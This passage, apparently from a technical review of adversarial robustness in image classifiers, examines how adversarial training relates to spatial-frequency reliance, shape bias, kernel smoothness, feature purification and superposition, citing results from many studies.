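Averaging an encoder's outputs over noisy copies of a picture works poorly if the encoder was not trained on noise, as is also true of averaging labels. Xia and colleagues therefore leave the encoder unchanged but add a denoiser before it and a small "mapper" network after it. They train both to bring the representations of noisy copies closer to that of the original picture. The table shows results for CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, at σ = 0.5 on pictures from 50 ImageNet classes.

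| Added to the encoder | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% |
| Mapper | 42.9% |
| Denoiser | 61.5% |
| Both | 72.6% |

A vote on labels with the same additions gave 73.3%, so moving the average inside the network makes little difference to classification. These figures cover only 50 classes, so they aren't comparable with those for the full ImageNet.

Xia and colleagues treat a representation as protected while its cosine similarity to the original stays above 0.5, but this threshold means little unless one knows how similar the representations of unrelated pictures are. Their attacks of length 16 pushed nearly all of CLIP's representations below that threshold, yet classification accuracy remained around 86%. They designed the attacks to change the representation rather than the label, so the 86% is weak evidence of robust classification.

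They also tested the protected CLIP encoder on matching photographs to captions, again with σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy fell from 26.8% at radius 0 to 4.4% at radius 0.25, whereas in the classification task it fell only from 86.7% to 79.0%. The encoder, the noise and the limit on slope were the same in both tasks, but many of the captions were close in meaning, which left much smaller margins between the correct caption and the closest wrong one.

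## Low spatial frequencies and object shape in robust networks

Prach and Lampert found that networks with a limited slope can make little use of faint patterns. In photographs, faint patterns are mostly fine ones, such as the weave of cloth or the grain of an animal's coat. Several groups have therefore asked whether robust networks rely on broad patterns rather than fine ones, and on an object's shape rather than its texture. Both questions suit the feature view, because a person can find a broad pattern or a shape in an image without knowing how any network responds to it.

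### Two meanings of "low-frequency"

*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) distinguishes between the frequency of an image and the frequency of a function. Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so sharp textures have high frequencies and broad shapes have low ones. Response frequency is how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes.

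The spatial frequencies a classifier relies on don't determine how fast its response varies as the image changes. A linear classifier that detects a fine checkerboard relies on the highest spatial frequency the pixels can hold, but its response varies slowly because its score rises in a straight line as the checkerboard gets stronger. The response can also vary extremely fast in a classifier that relies on the lowest spatial frequency, such as one that changes its answer every time the picture's average brightness rises by 1/255.

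A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. The two meanings are linked because the broad waves are much stronger in natural images. Suppose a coarse pattern shifts every image by +1 or −1 along some direction, depending on its class, and a fine pattern shifts it by only +0.1 or −0.1 along another. To add 1 to the score, a classifier needs a weight of 1 on the coarse pattern or 10 on the fine one. This weight, or gain, is the slope of the score along the pattern, so a classifier that relies on the fine pattern is ten times as steep. A perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to erase the fine pattern's evidence, compared with 1 for the coarse pattern.

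An ℓ2 bound allows an attacker the same amount of perturbation in coarse patterns as in fine ones, because the Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length. An ℓ∞ bound works in much the same way, because a wave with amplitude 8/255 fits the usual CIFAR-10 bound whether it repeats twice or fifteen times across the image.

A penalty on slope will therefore favour coarse patterns even though it doesn't mention frequency. If both patterns always agree with the label, training with a squared-error loss and a penalty minimises

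(w₁ + 0.1·w₂ − 1)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

where w₁ is the weight on the coarse pattern and w₂ the weight on the fine one. For any positive λ, the best w₂ is a tenth of w₁, so the fine pattern contributes only 1% as much to the score as the coarse one. The argument depends on amplitude rather than frequency. A zebra's stripes are fairly fine but very strong, and using them takes no unusual gain, while a faint change of light across a whole picture is coarse and easy to erase.

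Ordinary networks use fine detail because it helps them classify images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on severely filtered images. Accuracy still reached 50% when only fine detail remained, which people could hardly see, and was over 30% when only the broadest patterns remained and the images looked like blobs of colour.

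Networks tend to learn coarse patterns first. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) followed a network during training on CIFAR-10. After one pass through the data, the network could classify about 40% of the training images from waves that repeat at most four times across the picture. It learned fine detail later, which raised its training accuracy further. They suggest this gain might come from batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size and may turn faint signals into strong ones. In their tests, batch normalisation made a network pick up more fine detail, and it didn't always help when the training images contained only coarse patterns.

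The input gradient can show both how smooth a network is and which frequencies it responds to. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) take the Fourier transform of the gradient to get the network's sensitivity to each spatial frequency. The squares of these sensitivities add up to the squared length of the gradient. Sensitivity could therefore shift from high to low frequencies without the network becoming any smoother, or it could fall at every frequency alike. They find that the distribution of sensitivity across frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

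### Corruptions that adversarial training helps and harms

Yin and colleagues added waves of a single frequency and fixed strength to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the networks' errors. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with random noise both made the network far less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones.

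They then tested the same three networks on images with common kinds of damage. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity.

| | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.26 | 93.69 | 87.25 |
| Shot noise | 67.73 | 92.33 | 82.75 |
| Glass blur | 56.77 | 80.46 | 80.17 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.73 | 79.07 | 82.13 |
| Defocus blur | 84.56 | 83.71 | 83.55 |
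| Reduced contrast | 82.25 | 57.03 | 77.00 |
| Fog | 89.97 | 71.94 | 72.63 |

Noise and most kinds of blur mainly change fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly change broad patterns. Yin and colleagues conclude that both training methods push a network towards low-frequency information, which protects it against noise and most blur but makes it more vulnerable to fog and reduced contrast.

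The evidence of harm from adversarial training is weaker than it looks, because the adversarially trained network is already nine points less accurate than the ordinary network on undamaged images. Fog does hurt it more, lowering its accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 6.3 for the ordinary network. But reduced contrast lowers its accuracy by only 10.3 points, compared with 14.0.

Lowering contrast reduces accuracy more on larger photographs. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, report that a ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast pictures fell from 83.62% with ordinary training to 32.12% with adversarial training. As an explanation, they point to how reduced contrast changes the lowest frequencies. The gain argument is simpler. Lowering contrast makes coarse and fine patterns fainter by the same factor, and most of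 the change is at low frequencies only because most of the picture's contrast is there. A network with low gain needs strong evidence, so it should do badly on faint pictures whatever frequencies it uses. I think this result is better evidence of a smaller slope than of a change in features.

Yin and colleagues also found a case where frequency didn't predict robustness. They trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to added low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Their explanation is that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, which makes up little of a picture, but can't ignore coarse patterns in the same way.

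### Removing the fine detail directly

If relying on coarse patterns made a network robust, we could make one robust by blocking the fine patterns. Yin and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy rose to 87.70% under glass blur and fell to 81.91% under fog, a pattern much like the adversarially trained network's.

They don't expect such a filter to stop an attacker. An ordinary network is fragile at almost every frequency, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies will easily find errors at lower ones. They say this is why defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, have failed.

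A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image. Wang and colleagues noticed that neighbouring weights in the first-layer kernels of an adversarially trained network tended to be similar, which makes a kernel respond weakly to fine detail. They therefore took a network that had finished ordinary training and, without training it further, smoothed its first-layer kernels by adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

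| Network | Unperturbed | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, smoothed with ρ = 0.1 | 81.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial | 70.7 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Adversarial, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.8 | 33.7 | 17.5 | 13.1 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in robustness, and they point out that the smoothed ordinary network beats the adversarially trained one at the largest budget. But the smoothed network's accuracy under attack never reaches 10%, which a network would score by always predicting the same class. Smoothing also lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images by more than 22 points. Its accuracy under attack hardly changes when the budget triples, which may mean that PGD is getting stuck, and Wang and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack.

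The method smooths the kernel across the image, which isn't the same as making the network's output less sensitive. A kernel whose weights are all equal is already perfectly smooth, but setting ρ = 1 makes each weight nine times as large and the layer nine times as sensitive to broad patterns. So the experiment shows that smoother kernels are not enough for robustness, but it gives little evidence about whether lower sensitivity would have been.

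Smooth kernels don't seem to be necessary either. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared the total variation of kernels in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three convolutional networks. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights.

| | Total variation, ordinary | Total variation, adversarial | Accuracy under attack, adversarial |
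|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 110.20 | 63.59 | 22.27% |
| GoogLeNet | 36.53 | 22.79 | 31.23% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.35 | 19.96 | 36.11% |

"The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs" concludes that robust networks have much smoother filters on average. It measures smoothness by total variation, which is lower when neighboring weights differ less. Total variation fell in AlexNet and GoogLeNet but rose slightly in ResNet-50, the most robust of the three. Doubling every weight also doubles total variation, so a lower value can reflect smaller weights rather than a smoother pattern.

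In AlexNet, the smooth filters seem to help against random noise. When the researchers added such noise to the images, the first layer's outputs became rougher in the ordinary network but stayed almost unchanged in the robust one. But an attacker who knows the filters can choose a perturbation that passes through them.

### The frequencies that attacks use

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they contained far more fine detail than a photograph does. Perturbations of an adversarially trained network were mostly coarse, with a mixture of frequencies like that of natural images. We would expect this from the example with two patterns, where the penalty made each weight proportional to the strength of its pattern. Yin and colleagues suggest that this mixture of frequencies may also explain why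 robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people.

This doesn't hold for every dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the analysis on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, where the perturbations of ordinary networks were already at low to middle frequencies. Adversarial training only concentrated them further. They also limited the attacker to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency perturbations did the most damage to the ordinary network and low-frequency ones to the robust network. On the two larger datasets, the same frequencies did the most damage before and after adversarial training, which improved robustness across the spectrum.

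The difference is more likely to come from how much fine detail each network needs than from picture size. Although the finest wave in a 32-pixel image is a fairly broad one in a 224-pixel image, Maiya and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained on shrunken ImageNet pictures. Removing most of the highest frequencies during training made almost no difference to accuracy on the two larger datasets. If a band doesn't improve a network's accuracy, training shouldn't lead the network to give that band a high gain, however faint the band is.

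*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, cites work in which adversarial training made networks more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Given the results of Maiya and colleagues, this is probably not a general rule.

They then adversarially trained 64 networks for each dataset, each against perturbations of a single frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency. The networks resisted attacks at the frequency they had trained on. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted a fairly broad range of others, while those trained on low frequencies resisted a narrower range.

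A further experiment divided the training perturbation between the lower and upper halves of the spectrum. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, giving more weight to the lower half made networks more robust and less accurate on unperturbed images, although on ImageNet robustness fell sharply when the lower half had 90% of the weight. On CIFAR-10, the same shift raised robustness a little at first and then lowered it steeply. Training worked best when it covered the frequencies an attacker would use, which differed between datasets. This is what we'd expect if adversarial training flattens the network along the directions of the perturbations used in training. If coarse patterns were robust in themselves, training against fine perturbations should have worked on every dataset, because it pushes a network towards coarse patterns.

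The architecture matters as well. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial examples in the usual way and then filtered them, letting through more and more of the fine detail. For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy first rose to about 40%, because the pictures became clearer, and then fell to 0% as the finer parts of the perturbation came through. The coarse parts did almost no harm. (The peak of 40% isn't robust accuracy, since the attacker didn't know about the filter.)

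In vision transformers such as Swin, by contrast, the coarse parts of the perturbation alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and low and middle frequencies caused most of the damage. Adversarially trained convolutional networks showed the same pattern. But the transformers had only ordinary training, and the full attack still reduced their accuracy to 0%. A network can therefore be most vulnerable at low frequencies, as robust networks are, without being robust.

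The broadest comparison is Gavrikov and Keuper's *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), which tested 48 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture but different training. It measured each network's accuracy on images containing only the lowest or only the highest frequencies, divided by its accuracy on the full images. Networks that did relatively well on the low-frequency images tended to be more robust to PGD. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, robustness rose with this measure only up to a point and then fell.

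The results for fine detail were more one-sided. The networks with the best robust accuracy all had almost no ability to classify pictures from their high frequencies, but many networks that lacked this ability were not robust. Networks probably become robust partly by no longer using faint, fine patterns, because using them takes a high gain, which an attacker can exploit. A preference for coarse patterns looks more like a by-product.

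Robust networks also show little sign of getting better at using coarse patterns. In tests by Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, ResNet-50's accuracy on blurred pictures that kept only low frequencies was 38.98% after ordinary training and either 40.31% or 38.52% after adversarial training, depending on the norm. On pictures that kept only high frequencies, accuracy fell from 33.67% to 26.17% or 30.70%. The balance shifted towards coarse patterns mainly because the network became worse at using fine ones, which one could reasonably call selective smoothing.

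### A wider band of frequencies

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, reached a conclusion that is hard to reconcile with a simple shift towards low frequencies. They used critical band masking, a method from hearing and vision research that adds noise to an image in one frequency band at a time. If a little noise in a band stops an observer from recognising the object, the observer must depend on that band.

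They tested 14 people and 76 networks on grey ImageNet pictures with 16 possible answers. To leave room for the noise, they first reduced the pictures to 20% of their original contrast. They found how much noise brought accuracy down to 50% in each of seven frequency bands, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of the curve in octaves (doublings of frequency) is the observer's bandwidth.

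The human bandwidth was 1.00 octave, the same as earlier studies found for letter recognition. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Networks trained against stronger attacks were more robust, but their bandwidths were wider and so further from the human one. On this evidence, robust networks are sensitive to noise at more frequencies than ordinary networks are, including frequencies at which noise doesn't impair human recognition.

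The bandwidth, centre and height of the curve together explained 66% of the variation in robustness among the adversarially trained networks. But there were only about ten of these networks, and with so few, three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variation by chance. Across all 76 networks, bandwidth had no significant relation to robustness.

The reduced contrast is a more serious problem, because adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without added noise. Suppose one network classifies 90% of these images correctly and another 55%. Noise has to lower the first network's accuracy by 40 points to reach the 50% threshold, but the second's by only 5. Weak noise in almost any frequency band will do that, so the second network appears to depend on a very wide range of frequencies when it may just have low gain.

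Gavrikov and Keuper corrected for this by dividing each accuracy by the network's accuracy on the faint pictures without noise. They also used all 1,000 classes and the whole ImageNet validation set. The relation then reversed. Networks with narrower bands were more robust, and the adversarially trained networks clustered at the narrow end. They state the opposite in one summary sentence, so the direction is somewhat uncertain. They found no relation between robustness and the centre of the band.

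The widening therefore doesn't show that robust networks use more frequencies. As Subramanian and colleagues argue, it depends on adversarial training, because their adversarially trained networks differed only in attack strength. But it seems to require faint pictures as well. Their suggestion that narrowing a network's frequency band would make it more robust remains untested.

### Shape against texture

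Robert Geirhos and colleagues devised the usual test of whether a network classifies images by shape or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score between 96% and 99%, while ordinary convolutional networks usually score around 20%.

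Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen found that adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 3 raised the score from 26% to 65% in AlexNet, from 25% to 66% in GoogLeNet and from 22% to 70% in ResNet-50. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper extended the test to ℓ∞ training and to XCiT, a family of vision transformers. They report the share of all conflicting images that a network labels by shape, which gives lower figures because many answers match neither cue.

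| Architecture | Ordinary | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.61% | 44.30% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.42% | 43.98% | 43.05% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 18.28% | 43.28% | 44.92% |
| XCiT-S12 | 25.55% | not tested | 46.80% |

People score 77.55% on this measure. The effect hardly depends on the norm or the architecture, so it seems to be a general result of adversarial training.

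Their explanation is based on spatial frequency. Texture is local and consists largely of middle and high frequencies, whereas shape requires low ones. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, so the network classifies by shape when the two cues conflict. They admit that this doesn't explain everything.

Under this explanation, a network could acquire a shape bias without learning anything new about shapes. The test measures which of two conflicting cues the network follows, and it can follow shape more often simply because it has stopped responding to texture. Some of their other results are consistent with this. On line drawings made from the edges in a picture, which have no texture, ResNet-50's accuracy was 23.75% with ordinary training and 25.62% with adversarial training. On hand-drawn sketches, it was 61.25% with ordinary training and either 59.38% or 60.50%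 with adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered the transformer's accuracy on pictures with a random painting style from 57.75% to 48.75%, although it made the same network follow shape much more often when the cues conflicted.

Other tests seem to show a real gain. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen removed either shape or texture from pictures that both versions of a network had classified correctly. The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy on the altered pictures.

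| Altered pictures | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into squares and shuffled | 58.04 | 34.46 |
| Repainted in a random style | 10.68 | 15.62 |
| Pure black and white | 16.96 | 53.89 |
| Silhouettes | 3.95 | 22.30 |

Shuffling destroys the overall shape but leaves most of the texture, and it hurts the robust network more. The robust network does better on the other three kinds of picture. (GoogLeNet is an exception for repainted pictures, where accuracy fell from 13.74% to 12.54%.)

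The largest gain by far is on black-and-white pictures, and it may come as much from a smaller slope as from shape. Turning every pixel black or white makes the remaining patterns as strong as they can be, which suits a network that needs a strong signal. Lowering the contrast does the opposite, and robust networks do badly on low-contrast pictures. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) gradually pushed pixel values towards black and white and similarly found that more robust networks lost less accuracy. They read this as reliance on shape, since the process removes texture and keeps outlines, but we would expect the same result from a smaller slope.

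### Shape bias without robustness

Zhang and Zhu's own figures suggest that networks that acquire shape bias without adversarial training don't resist attacks, which is evidence against shape bias causing robustness. They trained an 18-layer ResNet in several ways on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on repainted pictures, counting only those whose originals the network had classified correctly. They also included an undertrained ordinary network to check that lower accuracy alone didn't change the result. The sizes given are for the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. After training, they tested every network against the same PGD attack.

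| Training | Unperturbed | Repainted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.02% | 7.25% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | about 60% | 7.16% | 0.01% |
| One-step attack, size 4 | 63.43% | 20.22% | 0.13% |
| PGD, size 1 | 69.42% | 18.31% | 0.18% |
| PGD, size 4 | 61.85% | 20.51% | 6.87% |
| PGD, size 8 | 54.42% | 18.81% | 14.25% |

Even the weakest adversarial training more than doubles accuracy on repainted pictures, and stronger training adds almost nothing. Robustness depends much more on training strength. The network trained with perturbations of size 1 is nearly as accurate on repainted pictures as the one trained with size 8, but it fails on almost every attacked image.

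That network may still resist smaller attacks than the one in the table. The comparison between the two networks trained at size 4 is more convincing. They have almost the same accuracy on repainted pictures, but under attack the PGD-trained network has 6.87% accuracy and the one trained with a single-step attack has 0.13%. Zhang and Zhu conclude that reliance on shape partly explains robustness, but I think their table shows that a network can rely on shape about as much as a robust one does and still be fragile.

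A more direct way to create a shape bias is to repaint the training pictures so that texture no longer predicts the label. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) compares several training sets of this kind. Repainted pictures gave a stronger shape bias than ordinary pictures, edge drawings gave a stronger bias than repainted pictures, and repainting the edge drawings strengthened it further. The study concerns damage such as noise and blur rather than deliberate attacks.

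Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 networks against adversarial attacks. One network, trained on repainted ImageNet pictures, had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 21% for the ordinary network. But the networks that did best against PGD were all adversarially trained, and among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant relation to robustness. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and lower above and below that. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that shape bias may limit how robust a network can be, but add that adversarial training alone could explain the pattern, since all the top performers had it.

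Subramanian and colleagues found similar results in their survey of 76 networks. Vision transformers and convolutional networks trained on very large datasets had some of the highest shape biases, but most of the networks without adversarial training had poor accuracy under attack.

The network trained on repainted pictures also counts against explaining shape bias by frequency. It relied much more on shape than the ordinary network did, but slightly less on low frequencies. Gavrikov and Keuper found that it kept 56% of its accuracy on coarse pictures, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. Across all 48 networks, however, the two biases are correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Adversarial training raises both, which probably accounts for much of the correlation.

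Shape bias is therefore best described as an effect of adversarial training, and there is no good evidence that it makes networks robust. It may still be a sign that the network's features have changed. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen looked for such changes by checking which of about 1,400 labelled concepts each internal unit responded to. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of colour detectors, raised the number of texture detectors by 34% and reduced the number of whole-object detectors by 20%. In AlexNet, units also responded to fewer concepts each.

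Although the robust network has a strong shape bias, it has more texture detectors than the ordinary network. To examine this, the researchers switched off one unit at a time in AlexNet and counted the decisions that changed. The texture units mattered nearly twice as much for texture-based decisions as for shape-based ones in the ordinary network, but about equally for both in the robust network. The label "texture detector" is misleading because these units seem to detect simple patterns that can form part of an outline as easily as part of a surface.

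They propose that simpler units leave an attacker fewer ways to mislead the network. But the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, without any attacker, also gained a shape bias and simpler units, with more units for colours and textures and fewer for objects and their parts. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, a network trained like this was not among the most robust, so this kind of change in features evidently isn't enough.

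## Small networks and proofs in which the true features are known

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so researchers have to infer which ones a network uses. Some avoid this problem by creating their own data. They choose the patterns that predict the label, set the strength of each, train a small network, and read from its weights which patterns it learned. Three studies of this kind differ on whether adversarial training replaces the network's features, cleans them, or removes some of them.

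### Strong, rare features and weak, common ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, model an image as a set of patches. Each class y has a robust feature u_y and a non-robust feature v_y, all perpendicular to one another. Every patch contains one of the two, plus noise ξ:

patch = α·u_y + ξ  or  patch = β·v_y + ξ

The robust feature u_y is much stronger than the non-robust feature v_y (α is much larger than β) but appears in few patches, like a cat's ears. The non-robust feature is about as weak as the noise but appears in many patches, like the texture of fur. The attacker's budget ε is about the size of β, so an attack can replace v_y with another class's non-robust feature but can only slightly weaken u_y.

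They train a two-layer convolutional network whose weights soon take the form A·u + B·v. Early in ordinary training, A grows in proportion to A² times the sum of α³ over the robust patches, and B in proportion to B² times the sum of β³ over the others. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger, so B grows first. Once the network is confident about its training images, the loss gives it almost no reason to increase A. They prove that ordinary training then gives nearly perfect accuracy on unperturbed images, but that a perturbation Δ that swaps the weak features almost always succeeds:

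P[F(X + Δ) ≠ y] = 1 − o(1)

Here F gives the predicted label, and o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as the patches get larger. In adversarial training, the attack cancels the weak features, so B stops growing while A continues. Li and Li prove that the final network is robust:

P[some Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε gives F(X + Δ) ≠ y] = o(1)

"Replacement" is a slight exaggeration, because the network keeps what it learned about the weak features and the robust ones outgrow them.

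In the simulation, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 8 and 15, so the non-robust feature grows first in ordinary training. If its strength were 0.8, its sum would be 7.7, and the argument would no longer imply that ordinary training favours it. With adversarial training at ε = 1.2, the network spent about 150 epochs learning mainly the non-robust features, with perfect ordinary accuracy and no robustness, before the robust feature became dominant.

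The guarantee against every perturbation seems too strong, though. An attacker can also add a rival class's robust feature, at strength 1.2, to all 16 patches. In a network with large weights that responds only to robust features, the true class's score is then proportional to 2 and the rival's to 16 × 1.2, or about 19. The rival also scores higher with other numbers that satisfy the proof's assumptions, because weak features grow first only if there are many patches, and each patch is another place to add the rival feature. The proof's one-step attack doesn't add rival features, because it only lowers the true class's score.

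Another problem with the simulation is that images of the two classes differ by only about 2 in any coordinate, so an attacker who can move each coordinate by 1.2 can make them identical. No classifier can then have a true robust accuracy much above 50%, and a higher measured accuracy would mean that PGD had missed adversarial examples. But the explanation of which feature grows first doesn't depend on the guarantee.

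Li and Li track accuracy and the match between weights and features rather than slopes, but we can calculate the slopes for their simulation. Their network uses a smoothed ReLU, which turns an input of 1 into 1/3 and an input of 2 into about 1.33. With a weight of 1 on the weak feature, the true class scores 5, and the absolute entries of its gradient sum to 15. The slope falls as the feature gets weaker, so an attacker needs a budget of 1 to reduce the score to zero. With the same weight on the robust feature, the score is about 1.33, the slope is 1, and the attacker needs a budget of 2. Switching to the robust feature therefore makes the score less sensitive relative to its size. This calculation leaves out the attack that adds a rival feature, because the rival's units have almost no slope until the perturbation activates them.

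For real images, they used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild datasets, matching the activations of an ordinary network for the non-robust set and those of a robust network for the robust set. They then tested networks on both sets throughout training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Ordinary training mainly raised accuracy on the non-robust set, while adversarial training limited that rise and raised accuracy on the robust set. This agrees with the theory, but a network that had only become less sensitive would also do badly on the non-robust set, because the evidence for the label there is faint.

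### Cleaning the features a network already has

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses data with no planted weak features. Each image has the form x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d perpendicular patterns, z contains the strength of each pattern in the image, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d patterns appear in any one image, each with a strength of at least 1/√k. The label is the sign of w\*·z, where the weights in w\* are all similar in size.

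They prove that after ordinary training many neurons have weights of roughly this form, up to scale:

w ≈ M_j + (k/d)·Σ w\*_i·M_i  (summing over all i ≠ j)

The first term detects one pattern. The second, called a dense mixture, adds a small amount of every other pattern. The mixture builds up because gradient descent moves each neuron slightly towards anything that correlates with the label.

Suppose there are 40,000 patterns, an image contains 100 of them at strength 0.1, and each neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.0025 on each of the others. On an unperturbed image, the contributions from the small weights mostly cancel, adding about 0.0025 to the 0.1 that a neuron gets from its own pattern. But an attacker can push all 40,000 patterns in the harmful direction at once. A perturbation of length 0.02 moves each pattern by only 0.0001, but it shifts every neuron's input by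 about 0.01 and the total over the 100 active neurons by about 1. If the first 0.05 of each neuron's input has no effect, the network's score is typically about 0.5, so the attack usually succeeds. Without the small weights, no perturbation of that length could shift the score by more than 0.2.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, starting from the ordinary network's weights, makes the network robust to every perturbation of length up to nearly 1/√k while hardly changing the weights. They write that the network will "neither learn new, robust features nor remove existing, non-robust features".

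Each neuron still responds fully to the same pattern as before and has lost only its response to the mixture. This fits neither simple view, because the network has neither exchanged its patterns for new ones nor become less responsive to everything. In the example, removing the traces shortens the gradient of the score from about 51 to 10, although the cosine between each neuron's weights before and after is 0.89.

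Even so, this result could also support the feature view. Every mixture points almost exactly along Mw\*, and the label is the sign of w\*·z, so without noise this direction alone would classify every image correctly. Under the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use, it is a useful, non-robust feature spread thinly over all the neurons. Adversarial training removes it, which counts as losing a feature if we look at the whole network and as cleaning existing features if we look at single neurons.

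The model also shows why robustness can require a nonlinear network. A linear classifier has to add up all the patterns, including those that aren't present, so a perturbation of length about 1/√d can fool it. A ReLU with a threshold can output zero for small inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that neither constant-degree polynomials nor a standard linearised version of their network can be robust on such data.

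Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in CIFAR-10 networks by comparing weights before and after adversarial training. Most neurons in AlexNet and a 34-layer ResNet stayed close to their earlier weights. The experiment's design made this result more likely, because adversarial training began from the ordinary weights and stopped once accuracy matched that of an earlier robust network. They explain that neurons can change too much, or even swap positions, if training continues. Starting from ordinary weights did not reduce robustness. Under a seven-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, the ResNet reached 46.0% accuracy, compared with 45.7% when training started from random weights.

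Other measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li fit the account better. They rebuilt both photographs and adversarial perturbations from the features of a robust network. Perturbations made against an ordinary network needed many more features than those made against a robust one, as we'd expect if attackers were exploiting dense mixtures. They also froze a ResNet's early layers at their robust weights and trained the rest in the ordinary way. Robust accuracy was still 0%, so robust early features don't protect a network if its later layers are fragile. Allen-Zhu and Li derive the mixture's sensitivity mathematically, but for the image networks they report weights and accuracies rather than slopes.

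### More features than dimensions

A network can also be fragile because of how it stores its features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. This works when few features are present at once, because interference from the overlaps then rarely adds up. An attacker can make it add up by slightly changing many features that overlap with the target feature.

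*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, introduced a small network for studying this and found that its vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also briefly tried adversarial training as a way to reduce superposition, but hesitated to say how much superposition matters for adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, took the idea much further. Their network squeezes 100 input features through 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them:

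x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network has no labels, so vulnerability was measured by how much an attack increases the squared reconstruction error. Making the features rarer led the network to store more of them and made it more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where it stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In one comparison, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one, but the arrangement of the features stayed much the same across the networks.

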